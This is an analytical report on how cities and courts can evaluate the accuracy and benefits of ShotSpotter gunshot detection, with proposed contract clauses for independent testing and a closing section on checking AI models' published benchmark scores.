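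The company has also used the courts to try to protect its records, suing two former employees for allegedly taking confidential documents and posting them online. They told a California court that the suit was meant to silence them for raising concerns about its business practices, South Side Weekly reported.

### What a long record of admissions can prove

Judges have admitted SoundThinking's evidence in many cases. The company presents this as proof of quality, and Clark and Dooher call the technology "court-tested and court-approved". The court record is some evidence of quality, because defense lawyers have a strong incentive to look for errors and company witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath. If ShotSpotter regularly reported gunfire that the other evidence in a case ruled out, somebody would probably have shown it by now.

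But few alerts reach court, and those that do are far from typical. In 2025 police received about 2,900 alerts for every time a company expert testified. Prosecutors choose shootings with a victim, casings or a witness. Suppose 500 of a city's 1,000 alerts are false, and officers find evidence of a shooting after 130 of the others. If prosecutors use only those 130, every alert they bring to court will be real, even though half of the city's alerts were false.

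The stops that reach court are selected differently, because a judge usually reviews a stop only if police found something to charge the person with. If a firecracker triggers an alert and officers search someone and then release them, that person has no criminal case in which to challenge the alert and would have to sue.

Even when there is a case, a court may never examine the evidence. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas. Flaum could review the Peoria stop only because Terrill Rickmon had pleaded guilty on condition that he could still appeal. Prosecutors can also withdraw disputed evidence or drop the charges, as they did against Michael Williams in Chicago. Defense lawyers sometimes give up the challenge. In a Delaware appeal, George (2025) argued that his client's trial lawyer was wrong to withdraw a motion against ShotSpotter evidence.

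Once a court has admitted the evidence, lawyers elsewhere can cite its ruling, even if the technology has changed since. The California Court of Appeal noted that nobody had shown that Oakland's equipment and review methods in 2018 were the same as Omaha's in 2012. The Nebraska ruling therefore couldn't replace a hearing on the system that had recorded the seven bangs in Hardy's case.

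## Measuring whether the system delivers the promised benefits

Courts examine alerts one at a time, but a city that pays for thousands of them also needs to know whether they do any good. Accuracy alone can't show this, because even a system that was always right would change nothing if neighbors had already called 911 or police arrived too late to help. And if one alert in a hundred led officers to a gunshot victim, the system could be worth having even if most of its alerts were wrong.

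To measure the effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the sensors. Many compare how things changed where a city installed them with how they changed elsewhere:

effect = change in areas with sensors − change in areas without

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in areas without sensors from the change in areas with them. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a mild winter, but not of other events that happened only in the areas with sensors. Those areas are also unusual to begin with, because cities choose them for their gun violence.

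### Earlier notice and more evidence, but no fewer shootings

Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, led a federally funded evaluation of ShotSpotter in Kansas City, Missouri, and Chicago. His Vital City article, *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, reports that alerts in Kansas City came a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call. New York's auditors lacked a comparable figure. The 93-second lead is less than a third of the five-minute advantage that New York's Comptroller said the company marketed.

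GPS data from patrol cars in both cities showed that officers stopped more often, and closer to the reported location, after an alert than after a call. They weren't necessarily closer to the shooting, because a false alert also has precise coordinates. In more than 26 percent of Kansas City cases, the alert and the call gave streets that didn't intersect. Piza takes this to mean the alerts were more accurate. They probably were, given the results of live-fire tests, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which source was right.

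Kansas City police also collected more casings and guns in the coverage area. But officers there were over 15 percent more likely to classify a report of gunfire as unfounded. The numbers of shootings, armed robberies and gun assaults didn't change, and police didn't solve a larger share of gun crimes.

*Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared each police district that got sensors with a mix of districts that did not yet have them, weighted to have similar trends beforehand. Between 2008 and 2019, police recovered about 11 percent more guns in districts with sensors. Fatal shootings, nonfatal shootings, other gun crimes and 911 calls about gunfire showed no significant change.

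A finding of "no significant change" doesn't rule out a sizable effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for fatal shootings runs from 0.7 fewer to 2.5 more per district. Districts with sensors averaged about three fatal shootings a month, so if the estimate is monthly, like the underlying data, the interval includes a fall of almost a quarter. The study's percentages for fatal and nonfatal shootings also need caution, because they imply that fatal shootings were more common, when nonfatal ones outnumbered them almost nine to one. Connealy and colleagues acknowledge that other enforcement may partly explain the extra guns.

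### What Durham got for its money

*Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) compared the three square miles with sensors to the rest of the city, before and during the 12-month pilot. Median response time to gunfire fell to 5.5 minutes in the pilot area, a drop 1.2 minutes larger than in the rest of the city. The slowest responses improved more, as the time within which officers reached 90 percent of incidents fell by 3.6 minutes.

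On the day the sensors went live, Durham's police also raised the priority of all gunfire reports, so they normally sent two cars instead of one. Because the new rule covered the whole city, the comparison between the two areas removes its effect only if the rule sped up responses equally in both.

The sensors' gains in arrests and evidence came from shootings nobody had reported. Alerts without a 911 call accounted for 7 of the 29 incidents with an arrest and 71 of the 145 in which police collected evidence. In one case, officers stopped a car taking an unreported gunshot victim to the hospital, and casings from the scene helped them arrest a suspect. Where somebody had also called 911, the sensors got police there a minute sooner, but Cook and Soliman found no sign that they made an arrest, a witness interview or the discovery of evidence more likely.

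The city paid $225,425 for the service and its connection to the dispatch system. That is about $3,200 for each of the 71 incidents with evidence, or about $32,000 for each of the 7 with an arrest. These figures exclude officers' time on 2.3 extra trips a day.

Of 52 known incidents in which somebody was wounded or killed, 50 prompted a 911 call and 26 prompted an alert. Equipment failure or human error caused eight of the 26 missed alerts, so a better-run system might have helped more people. Cook and Soliman identified one life that an alert plausibly saved. Officers reached a badly wounded man in under four minutes and stopped the bleeding. The first 911 call came 47 seconds after the alert. One year of data from three square miles was too little to show whether gun violence fell, and they drew no conclusion about it.

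### Slower help in other emergencies

An officer looking for casings after a gunshot alert can't answer another call. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured the effect of this in Chicago, where sensors went live in 12 of the 22 police districts at different times between January 2017 and May 2018. After the sensors arrived, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer to emergencies unrelated to gunfire. Officers reached the scene 13 percent later and were 9 percent less likely to make an arrest.

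The paper appeared in the *Journal of Human Resources* in July 2026, and a 2024 draft gives more detail. The paper covers Priority 1 calls, which involve imminent threats to life or property, from 2016 to 2022. Dispatch took about one minute longer and arrival about two minutes longer, compared with averages of 5 and 13 minutes. Only 3 percent of these calls ended in an arrest, so a 9 percent drop in the arrest rate means about 3 fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

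Dispatch slowed by 27 percent on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, compared with 14 percent on other days. Arrival times hardly changed during the day shift, which had the fewest alerts. Topper and Ferrazares also found that each extra alert in a district was associated with an 8-second increase in that day's average arrival time.

That last result explains only part of the two-minute delay, because districts with sensors averaged six alerts a day, which at 8 seconds each adds up to 48 seconds. Chicago also opened police data centers, on average 73 days apart from the sensors, and these could explain some of the rest, but the estimates hardly changed when Topper and Ferrazares adjusted for them.

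Alerts took up surprisingly little officer time for such a large effect. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that officers spent 75 hours a day on them, or about six hours per district. Even the most thinly staffed district had 231 officer hours on its worst day. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) raises a similar doubt, noting that Chicago gets 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month and got only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts with no accompanying call.

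A small extra load can still cause a long delay when almost everyone is busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with one patrol car that is busy a share b of the time:

average wait = average length of a job × b ÷ (1 − b)

If b rises from 90 to 92 percent, the wait grows by 28 percent. A district has many cars, so this is only an illustration, but it fits the finding that delays were worst on short-staffed days. A department with spare officers might see little delay.

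The main weakness is the arrival data, because officers failed to log when they reached the scene on about 45 percent of calls. Dispatch times were complete, so the one-minute delay in dispatch is the safer finding. The results also became less clear when Topper and Ferrazares left out the districts that never got sensors, though the estimates still pointed to delays.

### The dispute over Chicago's shutdown

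If alerts were slowing the response to other emergencies, switching off Chicago's sensors in September 2024 should have sped it up. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* (May 2026) reported that it did. In police beats (small patrol areas) that used to have sensors, officers reached Priority 1 calls 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before.

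Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had ended the contract, said the data "proves we're doing what works". The project's director, the sociologist Robert Vargas, told WTTW News it was "clear" that the system had wasted officers' time (*CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*, 2026). But two weeks later he told aldermen, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers" (WBBM Newsradio, *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*).

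SoundThinking objected that response times had also improved by 2.04 minutes in beats that never had sensors. Subtracting that from the exact improvement of 4.22 minutes in beats that had sensors leaves 2.18 minutes. The project had mentioned the smaller improvement elsewhere, but headlines used the larger number.

The company was also right that the project had compared spring and summer with fall and winter, when there are fewer emergencies. High-crime areas could benefit more from that seasonal drop, so subtracting the improvement in other areas doesn't fully correct for it. SoundThinking predicted that a year-over-year comparison would show almost no effect. The project then added one, comparing the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in beats that had lost their sensors and by 1.10 minutes in the others, a difference of 1.26 minutes.

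To support its point about seasons, the company published a monthly table in which beats with sensors were slower than the others in late spring and faster in winter. It said Chicago sees this reversal every year. But the table covers only one year, and the city switched off the sensors midway through it, so the reversal could be due to the season, the shutdown, or both.

SoundThinking's remaining objection to the comparison was that the South and West Sides are nothing like the quieter areas that never had sensors. Robert VerBruggen of the Manhattan Institute quantified this objection in The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism*. Response times started at more than 15 minutes in beats with sensors and around 10 in the others, so the slower beats had more room to improve. An 11 percent drop in both groups would have cut response times in the slower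 beats by 1.65 minutes, even if the shutdown had no effect.

| What the calculation allows for | Minutes | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.22 | 4.2 |
| Improvement in beats without sensors | 4.22 − 2.04 | 2.2 |
| The same, with matching seasons | 2.36 − 1.10 | 1.3 |
| The same, with equal percentage improvements | 2.36 − 1.65 | 0.7 |

Even the last figure still leaves a delay of about a minute, and Topper and Ferrazares also found a delay when the sensors arrived. But the project gave no margin of error, so the remaining delay could be due to chance.

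Missing data could also account for some of the drop in response times. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) found that police logged their arrival on 56.6 percent of dispatched 911 calls in 2024 and 59.6 percent in 2025. If police reached the extra logged calls five minutes faster than the rest, the average response time would appear to fall by about 15 seconds. The effect could be larger in beats where logging changed more.

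The company is only partly right to object that Vargas excluded gunshot calls. Vargas left them out because police records didn't always distinguish alerts from 911 calls. Excluding them makes sense for measuring whether other emergencies got a faster response. But the analysis can't show whether police now reach shootings more slowly, or don't reach them at all when nobody calls, and faster response to gunfire was the reason for buying the system.

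The project also reported that violent crime fell by 11.3 percent and homicides by 32.1 percent in beats that had lost their sensors, although supporters of the system had predicted a surge. But murders have fallen by nearly half over four years in Chicago and nationwide, as City Journal points out, so these figures can't show whether the shutdown helped or hurt.

Vargas promised a causal analysis for August, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). The UChicago Justice Project's *After ShotSpotter* page now offers data and code for repeating the original study, which addresses part of the company's criticism.

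### The vendor's evidence under the same tests

SoundThinking countered with six studies and a set of Chicago police figures, all showing faster response to gunfire:

| City | What was compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | Alerts and first 911 calls | Alert 93 seconds earlier | Measures notice, not arrival |
| Durham | Pilot area and rest of city | 1.2 minutes faster | Areas differ; new priority rule |
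| Winston-Salem | Alerts and residents' reports | Dispatch in 1.5 minutes, not 2.6 | Different incidents; dispatch only |
| Denver and Richmond, California | Alerts and 911 calls | About 14 to 26 percent faster | Different incidents; mixed results in Milwaukee |
| Camden, New Jersey | Gunshot patients with and without ShotSpotter | 3.7 minutes, not 5.4 | No effect on deaths |
| Pittsburgh | Alerts and 911 calls | About 5 minutes faster | Different incidents |
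| Chicago | Alerts alone and 911 calls alone | About 2.4 minutes faster | Different incidents; missing arrival times |

Together, these results are good evidence that police get to gunfire sooner with alerts, probably by a minute or two. They don't cover response times to other emergencies, so they don't contradict Topper and Ferrazares, since police could reach gunfire faster while taking longer to reach a burglary.

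Several of the studies would fail the tests that the company applied to the Justice Project. Durham's pilot area covered less than 3 percent of the city's land but had 29 percent of its shootings with a victim. The rest of the city is therefore no better a match for the pilot area than Chicago's North Side is for the South Side, but the company didn't raise that objection about Durham.

In Chicago police figures reported by WBEZ (2024), officers responded more than two minutes faster to alerts alone than to alerts accompanied by a 911 call. Police had an alert in both cases, so the alert can't explain the difference. The incidents, or the way officers logged them, must differ in some other way.

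Some of the speed may also come from police procedure. In Fayetteville, officers must go to an alert as soon as it reaches their phones unless they are handling something more urgent (Gettleman and Kendall). Gettleman and Kendall found faster dispatch and arrival after alerts but couldn't tell whether victims or investigations benefited. A city might save some of the same time by sending 911 reports of gunfire straight to officers' phones.

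The company's strongest evidence on crime is the Winston-Salem study, by Dennis Mares and Andrew Buettner of Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. It found 24 percent fewer aggravated assaults and homicides in the coverage area and a return of $15 to $25 for each dollar spent. Mares separately found a 46 percent fall in gun assaults in Cincinnati. Connealy and colleagues found only nine evaluations of whether the technology prevents crime, and they describe these two results as exceptions. They note that both cities covered much smaller areas than Chicago, where the effect might be harder to achieve.

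Crime might also have fallen without the sensors. Cities tend to install them where shootings have recently been high, and unusually high numbers often drop on their own. A comparison area accounts for this only if its crime had risen just as sharply beforehand. The return per dollar also depends on the estimated drop in crime, because most of the claimed savings come from prevented assaults.

### Do the sensors save 85 lives a year?

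The strongest claim for ShotSpotter concerns survival. In September 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which is separate from the Justice Project, compared shootings on either side of the borders between police districts with and without sensors. Streets just across a border from each other should be similar in most other ways. After the sensors went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side that had them, against an overall rate of 17 percent. With 2,124 shootings in the covered districts in 2023, that gives:

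0.04 × 2,124 = 85 lives a year

The Crime Lab researchers wrote that there was "roughly speaking, a 3-in-4 chance" that the technology saves about 85 lives. The Chicago Tribune's editorial board quoted those odds but still concluded that only a fool could miss the point, in an editorial the Star Tribune reprinted as *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024). SoundThinking cites the estimate in its main text but gives the odds only in an appendix.

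The best single estimate is 85 lives saved a year, but a 3-in-4 chance is weak evidence by the usual standards of research, and the data are also compatible with no effect. If the 3-in-4 figure is the chance that the true effect is above zero, and the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval runs from about 330 lives saved a year to 160 lost. If it is a conventional confidence level, the interval runs from roughly 230 saved to 60 lost.

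The border comparison has other limits. Officers, commanders and police data centers can also change at a district border. The calculation applies the effect found near the borders to every shooting in a district, but that effect may not hold several miles inside.

First-aid records suggest that the estimate of 85 lives saved a year is too high. Of 498 victims whom Chicago officers aided, only 30 had no 911 call. In the 2024 data, which cover about nine months, 8 of 160 alerts that led to first aid had no 911 call, or perhaps 11 a year. Even if all 11 victims would have died without an alert, more than 70 of the 85 would have to be people whose shootings were also reported by somebody, and who survived only because the alert gave officers a head start of a minute or two.

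At the 2024 rate, officers gave aid after about 220 alerts a year. If every life supposedly saved was among the victims they aided, the alerts would have saved almost two in five of those victims. The company counts 400 victims found and helped in Chicago over five years, or 80 a year, which is fewer than the number of lives supposedly saved each year. Police who arrive early can also help by calling an ambulance or making the scene safe for paramedics, and these records may not include that help. But the city never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics directly, according to WTTW News.

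In a more direct test in Camden, Anna Goldenberg and colleagues at Cooper University Hospital found that gunshot patients got help sooner with ShotSpotter, but Vital City reports that death rates didn't change. SoundThinking cites the faster response and leaves out the result on deaths.

Chicago's shutdown makes a better test possible. If the Crime Lab is right, the share of shooting victims who die should have risen from about 17 to 21 percent in the districts that lost their sensors. With 2,124 victims in the year before and, say, 1,500 in the year after, the standard error of the change would be:

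√(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 2,124 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 1,500) = 1.3 percentage points

A 4-point rise in the share of shooting victims who die would be easy to detect. But that share can also change because of deadlier guns or better surgery, so researchers would need to subtract the change in districts that never had sensors. Those districts have far fewer shootings, with about 750 victims before and 500 after, so the standard error would rise to 2.5 points and a real 4-point effect could easily look like chance. Two years of data both before and after would cut the standard error to 1.8 points. Chicago passed the two-year mark in September 2026, and researchers could now make a first attempt using its public records of homicides and nonfatal shootings.

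## Choosing an independent checker and writing tests into the contract

Whoever runs the survival comparison in Chicago will face questions about who paid for it. SoundThinking accuses its critics of bias, and the critics distrust the company's audits because the company commissioned them. A city can avoid some of this argument by choosing a checker before it signs a contract and stating in the contract what the checker may see, test and publish.

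### What independence requires

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes a standard for checking critical software, IEEE 1012, which US agencies already use for medical and military systems. Matthews and colleagues want cities to apply it to ShotSpotter. Checkers who meet the standard in full are independent in three ways:

- Technical independence means that they did not help build the system. They form their own understanding of it and use their own tools, or test any tools they share with the developer.
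- Managerial independence means that their own organization decides what to test, how and when. They can report the results without the developer's approval.
- Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control their budget, so it can't stop a test by cutting off the money.

The more harm a system's errors could do, the more independent its checker needs to be. The standard has four levels, and the top one covers systems whose errors could plausibly kill someone. At that level, checkers generally need all three kinds of independence. ShotSpotter probably belongs there, because its alerts bring armed officers to a scene and its recordings can help send people to prison.

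Chicago had nothing comparable. An April 2021 subpoena to the company sought records of any live-fire or similar tests of the Chicago system. Mike Will, a company vice president, replied that there had been none in any district and that "No documentation or materials exist." Yet that year the company's engineers described testing in new areas as routine. Either Chicago was an exception or the testing is less routine than they believed.

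Matthews and colleagues also rule out police departments as checkers, because police have "a shared interest in software's acceptance". This goes beyond the passages they quote from the standard, which require only that checkers had no part in developing the system. The extension is sensible, but it must also apply to public defenders, who benefit if ShotSpotter evidence fails.

Independence is also of little use without access. A reporter who takes no money from the vendor and has never met its staff may still have only public records to check.

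### Who has checked ShotSpotter

| Checker | Independence from the vendor | What it could examine | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth | Vendor hired it and supplied the data | Vendor's error records | Independent funding, ground truth |
| New York University's Policing Project | Vendor asked for the audit | Vendor's privacy practices | A brief to test accuracy |
| City auditors in New York and Chicago | Full | Police records | Recordings, acoustic expertise |
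| Police departments | Full, but they chose the product | Alerts and case files | Neutrality, time |
| University researchers | Usually full | Data that police released | Vendor's records, speed |
| Journalists | Full | Public records | Recordings, money for live tests |
| Public defenders and advocacy groups | Full | Public and court records | Neutrality |

The 2019 New York University audit shows why buyers should check what an independent expert was asked to do. It examined whether the sensors could be used to listen to conversations and found the risk very low. The company followed its advice and cut the time that sensors keep audio from 72 hours to 30. This change protects residents but makes missed shootings harder to investigate.

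Independent researchers can still lack the data they need. A recent study of Detroit found that ShotSpotter discouraged people from reporting gunshots and had no measurable effect on average police response times. Divya Ramjee of the Rochester Institute of Technology, who co-wrote the study, said that data on deaths, ambulance response times and solved gun cases could have made it more conclusive, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*.

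SoundThinking would leave the checking to its customers. It calls the leaders and residents of cities with ShotSpotter "the best judges of the efficacy and fairness of our technology". Residents are certainly the best judges of whether they want it. In a September 2026 poll of Chicago adults, 69 percent expected a gunshot detector to speed up the police response to gun violence, and 59 percent expected it to send police to places where nobody had fired a gun, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Both expectations may be right, but a poll can't show how often these false alerts happen.

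A city could combine these checkers to fill the gaps. Its auditor could direct the work and hire an acoustics laboratory, using money the city sets aside when it signs the contract. The contract would require the vendor to supply the recordings.

### New York: evidence without power

New York's Comptroller was independent and had much of the evidence, but could not change the contract. The 2024 audit found that most alerts went unconfirmed and made five recommendations to the police. According to the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024), the police rejected three. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor describes the same replies differently. In its account, the police disagreed with only one of the three, which was to evaluate the product before renewing, and neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations to adopt better performance standards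 and publish more data. Either way, the police committed only to following up on poor coverage and paying their bills on time.

New York City contracts must be registered by the Comptroller, who declined to register the renewal in February 2025. The existing contract allowed a three-year renewal, but the one submitted added an optional fourth year at $85,097 per square mile. The police had also signed it without the required legal approvals. The audit played no part in the decision, because the Comptroller may refuse registration only on procedural grounds.

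SoundThinking replied that the police had asked for the fourth year, and called the problem "an easily reconcilable technicality". That description seems to have been accurate, since thirteen days after the refusal SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million, or $7.3 million a year. The announcement doesn't mention a fourth year or the Comptroller's registration.

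The company also said it was "wholly incorrect" that the contract lacked performance standards and penalties. But Comptroller Brad Lander's complaint was that the contract had no penalties for false alerts, and he was right.

### Detroit: a pilot after the choice

In June 2026, Detroit's city council voted 5–4 to extend the city's ShotSpotter contract. Police wanted nine more months while officials weighed bids from SoundThinking, Motorola Solutions and Eagle Protection Agency. *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program* (Kinchen, 2026) reported the council's approval on June 30, the contract's last day, so the extension should run until about the end of March 2027.

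The police had already given the city a reason to test the system. In 2025, only 60 of 135 firearm homicides in the coverage area (44 percent) produced an alert, according to a police presentation cited in *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*. Some of the victims were presumably shot indoors, so the council needed to know how many. In the same presentation, police credited ShotSpotter with 78 arrests that year, while Michigan Public reports that the police chief put the number at 256. The police may have been counting different things, but a council can't use either figure without knowing what it counts.

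Detroit's request for bids calls for acceptance testing, but the summary in HigherGov's *City of Detroit Gunshot Detection System* mentions no error rate that a system must meet. The city also requires a live pilot. *Detroit police look at expanding gunshot detection technology into downtown, southwest* (Dailey, 2026) reports that the chosen vendor will run it, so the pilot will come too late to help the city compare bidders.

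The pilot will cover 2.24 square miles. If firearm homicides were as common there as in the 39 square miles ShotSpotter already covers, about eight would occur in a year. That is far too few to measure a detection rate, so the city would have to include nonfatal shootings and fire test shots.

The new contract should also require accuracy reporting for the 48 hours around New Year's Eve and July 4. According to BridgeDetroit, the company leaves those hours out of its accuracy reporting in Detroit because of the fireworks, but that is when officers most need to know how often an alert is wrong.

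### Chicago: 95 percent of what?

Before Chicago switched off ShotSpotter in September 2024, a working group of officials, activists and others discussed what should replace it. One member wanted a company that "allows us to validate their evidence", according to South Side Weekly. The group recommended that the city vet any replacement to "standards of forensic and scientific evaluation" before signing.

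Chicago asked for bids in February 2025. Systems had to cover the whole city and report incidents and their locations within 60 seconds, with 95 percent accuracy, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*. The article does not define accuracy, and the public listing for the city's *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Gun Violence Detection Technology* (2025) has dates and contacts but no technical requirements. The 95 percent could refer to precision, the detection rate, the share of alerts that arrived on time, or the share that drew no complaint. ShotSpotter easily met the 95 percent requirement by the Chicago police department's formula but fell far short of it when reporters matched alerts to known shootings.

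The budget is another problem. Covering all of Chicago's land, about 228 square miles, at ShotSpotter's average price would cost around $14 million a year. Nine firms bid even though the 2026 budget has only $5 million that the city could use for this.

In October 2026, Chicago's chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a pilot to judge "effectiveness, reliability and privacy protections". The passages from her letter in WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) include no measure of any of the three. The pilot would have tested one company's product, but after aldermen objected, Roberts said in November that the city would test several companies' products instead. She gave no definite date.

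Testing several systems is a clear improvement, especially if they cover the same streets in the same months. But CBS News' *Chicago public safety technology pilot program could include AI-powered gun detection system* reports that the city may also include an AI system that looks for guns, which Navy Pier already uses. Spotting guns and detecting gunshots are different tasks, so the city can't rank the systems by a single accuracy figure.

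The schedule is a bigger obstacle. Nearly 72 percent of voters backed a replacement in a November 3 referendum, and the council's deadline for awarding a contract or explaining the delay is December 18. If Roberts awards a contract by then, the pilot can't inform the choice.

Durham did these things in a better order, waiting for Duke University's evaluation of its pilot before voting in March 2024 not to extend the contract. The council in Springfield, Illinois, used its leverage differently, withdrawing a $1.1 million renewal in September 2026 while the mayor sought changes to the agreement (Gardner Lara, 2026, *ShotSpotter stalls*).

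### What a regulator can do

Regulators can also challenge accuracy claims, though usually after customers have bought the product. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, accused Evolv Technologies of making false or unsupported claims about its AI weapons scanners. Evolv had advertised that the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the complaint, one school's scanners missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student, while scanners elsewhere flagged laptops and water bottles. Evolv settled without paying a fine. It agreed not to misrepresent what its scanners could do and to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

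The Commission can demand the evidence behind a national advertisement, which a city auditor usually can't. But the settlement did not establish how often the scanners are wrong, so a school that wanted to buy one still needed a test. A figure like ShotSpotter's 97 percent might also be harder to challenge than a promise to detect weapons, because the company can show how it calculated the number and the dispute would be about what customers thought it meant.

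### Six clauses for the contract

Cities have the most leverage before they sign, and large cities have more than small ones. New York provided 29 percent of SoundThinking's revenue in 2025, according to Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate*, although most of that must have come from products other than ShotSpotter. Smaller cities could negotiate together. The thresholds and costs below are examples that each city would need to adjust.

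> **1. Error measures.** The city's checker shall estimate two rates every quarter, with no dates exempt: the share of alerts that were gunfire, and the share of outdoor shootings in the coverage area that produced an alert within 60 seconds and 25 meters.

To estimate the first rate, the checker could have three experts listen to 200 random alerts each quarter. If each expert spends ten minutes per recording and charges $150 an hour, that would cost $15,000 a quarter, or $60,000 a year. This is less than 1 percent of New York's annual fee but 16 percent of Springfield's, so small cities should share a laboratory or sample less often. The vendor will probably object to including holidays. The checker can report them separately but should not leave them out.

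> **2. Penalties for both errors.** The vendor shall credit the city a fixed sum, F, for each estimated false alert and a larger sum, M, for each estimated missed shooting, up to a quarter of the annual fee.

The ratio between the two sums determines how the vendor should treat a doubtful sound. If the chance that the sound was gunfire is p, sending an alert has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × F, and dismissing the sound has an expected penalty of p × M. The vendor therefore does better by sending the alert when:

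p > F ÷ (F + M)

In New York's contract F is zero, so the threshold is zero too. If a city thinks a missed shooting is nine times as bad as a false alert, it can set M at nine times F, and the vendor should then send alerts for sounds with more than a 10 percent chance of being gunfire. The vendor will say that penalizing false alerts could leave a wounded person undiscovered, which is a good reason to make M large but not to make F zero. The city will pay more under these terms, since the vendor will charge for the added risk.

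> **3. Raw outputs and logs.** The vendor shall give the checker the software's first output, every later change and the audio for all alerts and for a random sample of dismissed sounds.

Gunfire that the sensors detected but nobody reported can be found only by checking the dismissed sounds. In Houston, the system produced 15,449 possible gunfire incidents between December 2020 and February 2023, and reviewers sent police 5,450 of them, according to the Minneapolis auditor. If experts had listened to 200 of the other 9,999 and found that four were gunfire, they could have estimated that reviewers wrongly dismissed about 200 shootings.

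Storage is cheap, but keeping more street audio reduces people's privacy, so the vendor should save only a few seconds around each sound. The vendor will also object that its methods are trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement can protect those, and the checker doesn't need the source code to count errors.

Matthews and colleagues want an independent review of the code, and they point to FST, a DNA-matching program in which a defense expert found an undisclosed function that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A code review could find a similar fault in ShotSpotter, but it couldn't show how often the system mistakes a firecracker for a gun. A city that uses the recordings in court should ask for both a code review and a test that measures those mistakes.

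> **4. Blind tests.** Before launch and once a year afterward, the city may test the system with gunfire, fireworks and other known sounds without telling the vendor the dates.

A test with 103 gunshots and 299 fireworks would need 402 separate sounds. If three officers spent half an hour on each, at $80 an hour, it would cost about $48,000 plus materials. The vendor will want a second chance if it fails, since a sensor may have been broken that night. That's reasonable, but it makes passing easier. If an inadequate system has a 5 percent chance of passing one test by luck, its chance of passing at least one of two is:

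1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent

To keep the total chance near 5 percent, the city should make each test strict enough that such a system would pass only 2.5 percent of the time.

> **5. Publication.** The checker shall publish its methods, results and as much of the data as privacy allows. The vendor has 30 days to identify errors and trade secrets and may attach a reply, but it may not block publication.

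This clause protects the checker's managerial independence. The vendor will worry that people will misread the data, which was also the New York police department's reason for not committing to publish more. But withholding data doesn't prevent misunderstandings. An opinion piece in City Limits quotes the New York auditors' finding that published police data did "not support a comprehensive assessment" of the tool. For the city, publishing mostly risks embarrassment and legal trouble, because defense lawyers will use a bad result in court.

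The contract should also be public, so that anyone can look up what an accuracy target means. A Chicago alderman asked for a copy of the city's ShotSpotter contract at a budget hearing in October 2022, and Walker (2022) supplied it in *Request for Information from Annual Appropriation Committee Hearing*.

> **6. The decision.** The city shall renew the contract only if the 95 percent confidence intervals for both rates lie entirely above their targets. It shall end the contract if either interval lies entirely below its target. Otherwise, the vendor shall have a single six-month period to improve.

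If the target for precision is 50 percent, a sample of 200 alerts has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the vendor would need a result of about 57 percent to be sure of passing. If the vendor asks for a larger sample, it should get one, provided it pays the extra cost and does not choose the checker.

The vendor's best objection is that accuracy isn't the purpose of the product. A city that agrees can add a third target, such as the number of gunshot victims police found through an alert when nobody had called 911. Committing to these targets is politically difficult because the council may have to drop a product that voters like or keep one that its members campaigned against.

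Without such a rule, people can judge the same results however they like. In the cities it reviewed, the Minneapolis auditor found "consistent ambiguity" about what would count as success. In Houston, the 5,450 alerts led police to 54 gunshot victims and resulted in 99 arrests. Police emphasized the evidence recovered and three lives they said the system had helped save, while council members asked what each result had cost.

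## Checking a frontier AI model's published test score

Companies that sell frontier AI models also advertise accuracy figures. Most of these are scores on benchmarks, sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for a new model, listed 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) and 100 percent on ExploitBench (hacking). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can learn or do anything a person can.

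These scores have a better basis than ShotSpotter's 97 percent, because somebody marks every answer instead of waiting for complaints. But a buyer still needs to ask:

- What software surrounded the model, and what did it let the model remember?
- How many attempts did the model get, and which of them counted?
- Is the version that took the test the one on sale?
- Who marked the answers: a program, another AI model or people?
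- Could the model have seen the questions or the answers in training?

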